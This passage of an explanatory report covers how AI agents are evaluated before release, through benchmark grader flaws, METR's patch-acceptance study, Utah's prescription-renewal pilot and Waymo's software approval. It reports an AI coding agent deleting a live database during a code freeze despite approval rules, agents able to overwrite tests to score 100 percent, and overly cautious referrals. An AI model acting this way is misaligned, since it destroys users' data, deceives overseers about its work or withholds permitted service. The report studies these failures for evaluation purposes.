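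In 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the shop tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. These tasks belong in the test because a real agent has to refuse such requests. But the grader can't distinguish a correct refusal from no response, since both leave the database in the same state. This matters less for a strong agent than for a weak one. An agent that passes 90 percent of the airline tasks, including all those that require a refusal, has still passed 52 of every 62 others, or 84 percent. One that passes 50 percent may have passed only 12 of every 62, or 19 percent.

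Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements. A task has task validity if an agent can pass it if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. An evaluation has outcome validity if the grader's verdict matches what happened. Seven of the ten tests violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their makers reported results. The table lists some errors by type of grader. SWE-bench Verified and KernelBench test programming, and WebArena tests website use.

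| Grader | How it decides | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Looks for the right answer in the agent's reply | In tau-bench, an agent that recites the whole database passes some tasks |
| State comparison | Compares the final database with the correct one | In tau-bench, an agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks |
| Unit tests | Run fixed checks on parts of the code | In SWE-bench Verified, incorrect code can pass 5.2% of tasks |
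| Fuzz tests | Compare the code with a correct program on random inputs | In KernelBench, the inputs varied too little, which raised scores by 31 points |
| AI judge | A model reads the reply and gives a verdict | In WebArena, the judge accepted empty replies to some tasks |

Daniel Kang, one of the checklist's creators, adds in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that WebArena's judge could not reliably tell that 45 + 8 is not 63. Other faults were outside the graders. In SWE-Lancer, another programming test, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100 percent without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, which tests general computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because real websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

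Faulty answer keys also make agents look worse than they are. Princeton HAL's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some keys contained the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to cancel flights against the policy. A company that required agents to pass these tasks before release would have blocked an agent for following the policy.

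Several groups have since made corrections. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* announces a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38 percent. Princeton HAL now bases its main results on the 26 airline tasks without known faults. Sierra's *tau2-bench* lists more than 75 fixes in the version released in March 2026, many of which came from outside Sierra, including from an Amazon audit and from Anthropic. However, the team behind Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, writes that many known problems with benchmarks are never fixed.

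Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* has only 26 tasks left after the removal of faulty ones, and the best agent completes 83.1 percent of them. If repeated runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way, so reaching a pass mark of 80 percent would be weak evidence that such an agent really succeeds that often. The leaderboard also scores how consistently each agent's outcomes repeat, but consistency is worth little to customers if the agent consistently fails. One agent that completed 78.5 percent of the tasks scored 0.50 for consistency, while another that completed only 32.1 percent scored 0.69.

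New tests can introduce new errors. In March 2026 Sierra added a banking test in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model completed about 25 percent of the tasks, and 40 percent when it received exactly the documents it needed. But *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed runs and found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the answer key contradicted the instructions or depended on something the instructions left open. Some of the failures Sierra reported may therefore reflect faulty tasks.

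A company's private tests seldom get this kind of scrutiny, but its engineers can do two easy checks themselves. They can run an agent that does nothing, which should score close to zero, and a script that performs the correct actions, which should score 100 percent. The checklist recommends using this kind of script.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A test without such faults may still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The agent changes the code to fix each problem, and the grader runs unit tests on the result. A manager who sees a score of 60 percent might conclude that 60 percent of the agent's fixes would satisfy the people who run the projects.

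METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines that inference. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it into the project. METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide whether to accept such changes, from three of the 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems, and gave reasons for any they would not accept. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

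The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches, so human graders are inconsistent too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, which turns a rate of 34 percent into a score of 50 percent. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

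Many of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. These problems take up maintainers' time but may not affect users. In other cases the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code, even though it had passed every test. A company that relies only on such tests to decide when to release code will release some of these faults.

The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was growing. Test scores rose 9.6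 points a year faster, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that led the field when released.

OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure programming ability, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks models' scores, labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI at first recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It later audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some graders reject correct solutions for lacking details that the task never mentions, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

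If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80 percent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole test. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The audit matters for deployment because OpenAI says it uses such results in its own deployment and safety decisions.

### How firms decide

Many companies deploy agents without requiring them to pass a formal test. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected outcomes and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different groups of users. In such cases, much of the evaluation happens after release and involves the first customers.

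The teams had practical reasons. Public data are scarce in regulated fields, and creating a test set can take experts months. Some results also arrive late, so a team whose agent prepares insurance approvals may learn of an error only when a payment fails to arrive or a patient has to wait. In the survey, 74 percent of respondents said that people checked their agents' output, 52 percent used AI judges and 42 percent used fixed rules; some named several methods. Only 31 people answered that question, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share using human checks could be from about 57 to 86 percent.

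These teams mostly limited the harm their agents' failures could do instead of proving that failures were rare. In the survey, 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One interviewed team's agent could read the company's systems and write bug reports but could not change the systems. Other teams let an agent write only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and checked the result before using it.

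*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a later survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members, conducted in August 2026. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32 percent already allowed some low-risk changes to go live after automated checks alone, and another 24 percent were building towards this. Together they made up 56 percent, down from 75 percent in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

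Company policies rarely change that much in a month, and the two surveys questioned different, self-selected groups, so part of the fall probably reflects who answered. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among them, from 88 to 61 percent. Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause. Over the same month, reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent, so respondents may be using automated tests more but be less willing to rely on them alone.

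Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61 percent said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. This is a share of respondents, not of releases, so it isn't a failure rate. A company that releases 50 changes a year, each with a 2 percent chance of such a failure, has a 64 percent chance of at least one. To judge its tests, a company needs to know how many releases passed, how many of those later failed and what the failures cost. It also has to detect the failures, and practitioners in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) warn that some are silent.

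The percentages aren't directly comparable because Pan and colleagues asked how teams check an agent's work, while VentureBeat asked whether changes can go live without a person's approval. In both samples, most organisations still involved people. But human approval can be inconsistent. METR's maintainers, for example, turned down a third of the patches that their projects had once accepted.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

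Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, describe an AI coding agent that deleted the live database a service's users depended on, erasing the records of more than a thousand people. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and despite instructions that required human approval for any change. No pass mark on a test of code quality would have prevented the deletion. The paper's one-sentence account, which cites an earlier report, doesn't cover the tests that the agent had passed or who had given it access.

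A test like SWE-bench could not have shown that an agent might destroy a live database, because it doesn't give the agent one and its grader examines the finished code. Reviewers like METR's maintainers would also have missed the problem, because they see the proposed change and not everything the agent did while writing it.

Tau-bench's method comes closer, since its grader would detect missing records. But someone would have to think to write a task in which a freeze is in force and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing would also pass, so the tester could pair each such task with an otherwise identical one that has no freeze and that the agent has to complete.

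*SABER* (2026) is a safety test for coding agents that targets this type of failure. The agent works in a realistic project, and the grader examines both the record of its actions and the state of the project afterwards. A suitable scenario could have caught an agent prone to destructive changes. But the test's sandboxes don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, accounts with different access rights or long-running services, which often determine what an agent can damage in production. Qi and colleagues rated seven more familiar tests, including SWE-bench, and judged that none had operational constraints or the severity of consequences as a main target.

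Even a well-designed test can miss a rare failure. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 3,000 test sessions without a violation to show that the agent breaks a freeze less than once in 1,000 sessions.

Testing the agent's permissions takes far less work. An engineer can make a copy of the production system with the same access rules and try to delete a record using the agent's credentials. If the database rejects the request, the agent can't delete records with those credentials, whatever it tries. The instruction to ask for approval worked only if the agent obeyed it. The developer of a coding agent can't run this permissions test for every customer, because only the customer knows what the agent's credentials give it access to.

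Blocking the agent's access also prevents it from making useful repairs. A company that wants those repairs could first make sure it can restore the database from a backup, then grant access for one approved change at a time.

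## Utah's prescription-renewal agent

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI agent renew prescriptions, a task that the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The agent's owner, Doctronic, runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. At first a physician approves every renewal, and the state intends to reduce that review as evidence of safety accumulates. Utah's stages give the agent more autonomy, unlike Anthropic's stages for Claude in Chrome, which mostly added users. The main measurement behind Utah's stages is how often physicians agree with the agent.

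### What the state allowed

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company for a limited period, with the relevant regulator's consent, to find out whether the rules should change. For Doctronic, that regulator is the state's licensing division, which agreed not to penalise the company for letting its agent authorise renewals. Injured patients can still sue. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, all three parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

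A patient proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and new illnesses. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of drugs eligible for renewal had 192 entries, from vitamin C to the blood thinner apixaban.

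### The rule for reducing review

The signed agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some reports describe the first phase differently from the signed agreement. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, for example, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. This resembles a later amendment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

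The amendment fixes a weakness in the original rule, under which 250 patients who mostly renewed allergy pills and blood-pressure drugs could have ended prior review for blood thinners as well. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before prior review ends for every class. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Renewals for the same patient aren't independent trials, because they depend on the same medical history.

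Neither version sets a pass mark. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no minimum rate. The office decides whether to allow the second phase, so the number 250 only determines when it may do so.

Utah's later agreements are stricter. Legion Health's agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. According to a comparison by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the agent on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. In pilots where an AI system prescribes new treatments, two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to advance only if agreement is at least 95 percent and the system has never missed a mandatory stop.

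### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 visits (99.2 percent). If these visits were a random sample, the true rate would be between about 98.0 and 99.8 percent.

The sampling error is small, but the study tested urgent-care visits, not renewals. Those visits usually concern a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-term medicine is still working and safe. The matching also seems to have been lenient. The agent's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in only 81 percent of visits. It differed in about 95 visits, but only 4 visits had different treatment plans, so at least 91 plans counted as matching despite different diagnoses. This may be reasonable, since many minor illnesses call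 for the same treatment, but it makes the 99.2 percent agreement on treatment plans less impressive.

Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study impressed Utah's commerce department. The state still required physicians to approve every renewal at first, which was sensible because the study had tested a task other than prescription renewal.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab tests. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the remaining 9 percent. They considered 69 percent of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly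 cautious.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The uncertainty in the agreement rate depends heavily on that number. If there were 100 requests, and therefore 72 recommended renewals, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 82 to 96 percent. With 250 requests it would run from about 86 to 95 percent, and with 1,000 from about 89 to 93 percent.

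Fierce Healthcare also reports a 97 percent approval rate, which counts every renewal that either of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve, and must have approved about two-thirds of them to raise the rate from 91 to 97 percent.

This procedure can only raise the score, because renewals that the first physician approved get no second review. If the two physicians are interchangeable, a second reviewer would have held back about 6 percent of all recommended renewals after the first had approved them, leaving only 85 percent approved by both.

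On the same assumption, the physicians would agree with each other about 88 percent of the time, with both approving 85 percent of cases and neither approving another 3 percent. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, in which the office told the medical licensing board that reviewers agree with the agent as often as with each other. The 88 percent estimate also suggests that a second physician might fail Legion's 98 percent test, although Legion's narrower list of medicines may cause fewer disagreements.

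The 91 percent covers only the renewals the agent recommended. The next table shows the published percentages scaled to 1,000 requests, assuming that the physician would have renewed the prescription in each "overly cautious" referral.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Agent refers to a physician | 87 | 193 |

The agent and the physician agree on 848 requests. An agent that renewed every request would agree with the physician on 742, because most requests are routine. The most useful number for deciding whether to remove prior review is the share of doubtful requests that the agent would let through. The physician would have held 258 requests, and the agent would have renewed 65 of them, or about one in four. That share falls to about one in ten if a renewal counts as acceptable whenever either physician approved it.

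Most of these disagreements may be harmless. Doctronic graded them on a published scale of medical risk, and the cases it reported in the first months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that after about three months neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But Doctronic graded only disagreements, so the grades don't cover cases in which the agent and the physician made the same mistake.

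### What agreement leaves out

Mistakes shared by the agent and the reviewing physicians are a particular concern because the physicians worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its agent gathered. If a patient doesn't mention that they have developed kidney disease, the agent and the physician may both approve an unsafe renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the limits of the pharmacy database. The database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood-pressure readings or a doctor's note that the patient should stop taking one. The office acknowledged that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

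The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, adds that clinicians may trust a computer's recommendation too much (automation bias). Doctronic could measure this by having physicians decide some requests before they see the recommendation. It could also mix in a few fictitious requests that a careful physician should refuse.

A physician's approval also doesn't show how the patient fared. The state said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the pilot was tracking safety, costs and whether patients kept taking their medicines. Three months in, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The lack of reported harm in phase one is evidence that the agent is safe when paired with a physician, but much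 weaker evidence that it is safe alone.

The 250 cases also cannot rule out rare serious errors. By the 3/n rule, finding no serious errors in 250 independent cases is compatible with a serious error in up to 1.2 percent of renewals. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an agent that handled 1,000 renewals a month in phase three would make about one serious error a month. Reviewing a 5 to 10 percent sample would catch one every 10 to 20 months on average. The state would have to rely on complaints, pharmacists and health records to find the others.

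Deliberate misuse needs a separate test. An outside team attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. That is reasonable for typical users, but it doesn't adequately address people who try to deceive the agent. In phase one, a physician may notice the deception before the pharmacy receives the prescription, but in phase two the review comes too late to stop it.

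The agent may also change between measurement and release. Doctronic's other co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where it has been too cautious. This would spare patients unnecessary waits for a physician, but a more permissive agent might also approve more unsafe renewals, so the 91 percent figure would no longer apply. The office says it isn't rushing to reduce the caution.

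### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued on medical grounds that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

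The state refused the next day. The office and the licensing division said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the office could cancel it at any time, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates and help assess future pilots.

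The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but it doesn't justify the later phases, where the safeguard it relies on becomes weaker.

The office addressed the medical argument more fully in its May memorandum, saying that ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests after a limited look at each, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill, usually of up to 30 days, without the prescriber's permission. Delay is also dangerous, because patients who run out of medicine may stop taking it, and by one estimate in the memorandum, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But the office conceded that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor has information the agent lacks, for example from an in-person conversation or a physical examination.

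Much of the dispute arises because the board compares the agent with a careful physician, while the office compares it with the care patients actually get. The office acknowledges that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited. An audit of ordinary renewals in Utah, using the same risk scale, would help settle the question more than another agreement rate from Doctronic.

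The office decided not to require access to patients' health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note why any of them declined. One of its reasons was that physicians review every renewal in phase one, so the office would need to reconsider the decision before phase two. Another was that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes blood tests for patients taking some drugs on the list, including the blood thinner rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

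The office acted on some of the criticism. It removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. It also told Doctronic to drop a clause denying liability for malpractice from its terms of service.

In June the American College of Physicians urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. It wanted tests of whether the agent misses clinically significant problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals, because agreement rates alone don't establish safety. No agreement rate from Doctronic's own physicians, however high, would meet this demand.

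### The pilot in late 2026

When Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) appeared in March, there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The office has since commissioned one, which includes a check of the data Doctronic reported. It has also formed a working group with the licensing board.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. The office's FAQ mentions neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

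The state has widened the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Evaluators from outside the state government will vet new proposals before the office approves them.

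## Waymo's approval of driverless software

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software uses sensors to track the road, predicts what other road users will do, and steers, accelerates and brakes. A driverless car is therefore an AI agent whose mistakes can kill people. In California, state regulators approve where the cars may operate, as Waymo describes in a filing from late 2025. But Waymo itself judges whether each software release is ready, and it has published more about how it does this than most developers of AI agents.

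### The criteria and who signs

Waymo's goal for each release is "absence of unreasonable risk", which US law requires of vehicles on public roads. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides the risk into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi fleet, such as an intruder getting into a car. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each kind, and these criteria form the branches of its safety case.

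*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria. The table shows the evidence for all of them except system safety and cybersecurity.

| Criterion | Evidence | What Waymo compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Tests attached to each written requirement | A pass, or a remaining risk no higher than "very low"; higher risks go to risk management |
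| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start | A reference model of driving behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions and near misses | Human crash rates, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests, road monitoring and simulation | Minimum scores and target rates |
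| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and others | Targets that depend on the setting |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries | Required coverage and performance |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs found on the road and in simulation | Resolution of every relevant bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Individual approval of each risk above "very low", and deadlines for resolving it |
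| Field safety | Continuous monitoring of the fleet | Whether a new risk calls for action, including suspending the service |

Three tiers of staff turn this evidence into a decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets beforehand, then approves or rejects the release.

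The board also decides how to deploy a release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, give some cities fewer miles than others, and set how quickly cars receive the new software.

Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation but doesn't publish the numbers, so an outsider can't check whether a release met them. The board weighs the criteria together qualitatively, without combining them into a score or giving any of them priority, though Favaro and colleagues say that single events have blocked deployments. A separate team writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but both work inside the company.

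When Waymo approves driverless software, it is predicting how the cars will drive. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company monitors the cars after release to see whether they meet the metrics on which it based the approval. In a 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues expected that it would take years to gain high confidence in measures such as crash counts.

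### How many miles would prove it

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by mileage alone. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million), a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

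Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail the test despite saving lives. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

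By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. Waymo says on its safety data page that this is still too few miles to compare deaths separately. The miles also come from many versions of the software. One version, whose school-bus fault is described below, was in wide use for about two months. At two million miles a week, the rate the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave in October 2025, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had an 84 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

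### What replaces the miles

Waymo uses simulation to create dangerous situations that a car would rarely meet on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such programme, which compares the software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the conflict, a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond.

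These results hold only if simulated road users behave like real ones and the scenarios cover the important dangers. Reconstructing human crashes is a poor way to test for mistakes that only a machine would make.

Less severe crashes provide evidence much faster than deaths. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that Waymo's rate is lower. Using these crashes to predict deaths assumes that both fall in proportion, which may not be true because Waymo's advantage depends on the type of crash. Waymo has 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer in front-to-rear collisions. So far, Waymo's injury crashes seem less likely to be severe. About 3 of roughly 180 involved a serious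 injury or a death, or under 2 percent, compared with between 5 and 6 percent for human drivers, but three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's share precisely.

Waymo also relies on gradual expansion. A new version that caused injury crashes at twice the human rate would have seven or eight in its first million miles. Waymo would normally expect fewer than one, so it would notice. But a version that had twice the human rate of serious-injury crashes and was otherwise normal would have a 66 percent chance of having none over the same distance. A small rollout can therefore reveal frequent failures but is likely to miss rare ones, much like the pilot of Claude in Chrome. Its results are also a reliable guide to later performance only if the first streets and weather resemble the later ones.

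None of these methods has to prove safety by itself. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already has. Mileage is more useful on this view, but the conclusion depends heavily on the earlier evidence, so an outsider who doubts Waymo's simulations will also gain less confidence from its crash-free miles.

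### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo regularly compares its record with that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table covers the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Waymo plots its 95 percent confidence intervals as bars on graphs, so the intervals here are recalculated from its published counts, on the assumption that the human rate is exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
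|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, so the remaining doubts concern the comparison. Waymo's researchers designed it and published the method in peer-reviewed articles such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They took the human rates from police reports in the same counties and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to police. They didn't do this for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than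 they are in those categories.

The human figures also exclude freeways and don't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The average human driver is a modest standard too, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than recent models with human drivers. Waymo researchers took part in that study too.

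The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own estimate of Waymo's crash rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the rate 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The estimate covers only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. It isn't directly comparable with Waymo's own estimate because it includes crashes without injuries, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole advantage to choices the company made.

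This evidence from actual use is much stronger than the equivalent for the other agents discussed so far. It still can't settle whether to approve the next release, because it averages over all the earlier ones. Waymo says the comparison doesn't establish that a car is "safe enough", and leaves that judgement to its approval process.

### The school-bus violations

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

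Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The feature had been harmless, but after that change it sometimes made a car waiting for a school bus move off, because the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

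Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release went into wide use. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and traced the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone.

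Monitoring after release worked, though it took eight weeks from the first known case to the last repaired car. Release testing had missed the fault. There were twelve citations in roughly 16 million miles, or one per 1.3 million, so ordinary test driving could easily have missed it. A scenario with a stopped school bus might have caught it, and Waymo's criterion on the rules of the road calls for scenario tests. Waymo doesn't explain in the recall report why its tests missed the problem.

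The crash comparison couldn't reveal it either, because there were no crashes. Favarò and colleagues warned in 2023 that aggregate measures can hide poor performance in particular situations, which is why Waymo also judges individual events.

Outsiders played a large part in exposing the violations. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a car in Atlanta, and judged from Waymo's mileage that earlier incidents were likely. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19 violations. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that at least five of these happened after the update, and that the district said Waymo had refused its request to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. On 24 November Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving near schools at those times or planned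 to, and whether it would file a recall.

### What the recall could reverse

On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Owners usually have to bring recalled cars in for repair, but Waymo owned all of these and had already updated them. The filing created a public account of the fault and a stated remedy that NHTSA could later check, without changing how the cars drove.

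A different recall in 2026 involved Waymo cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it was still developing a fix. In Austin, by contrast, Waymo relied on the update and kept its cars on the road during school hours.

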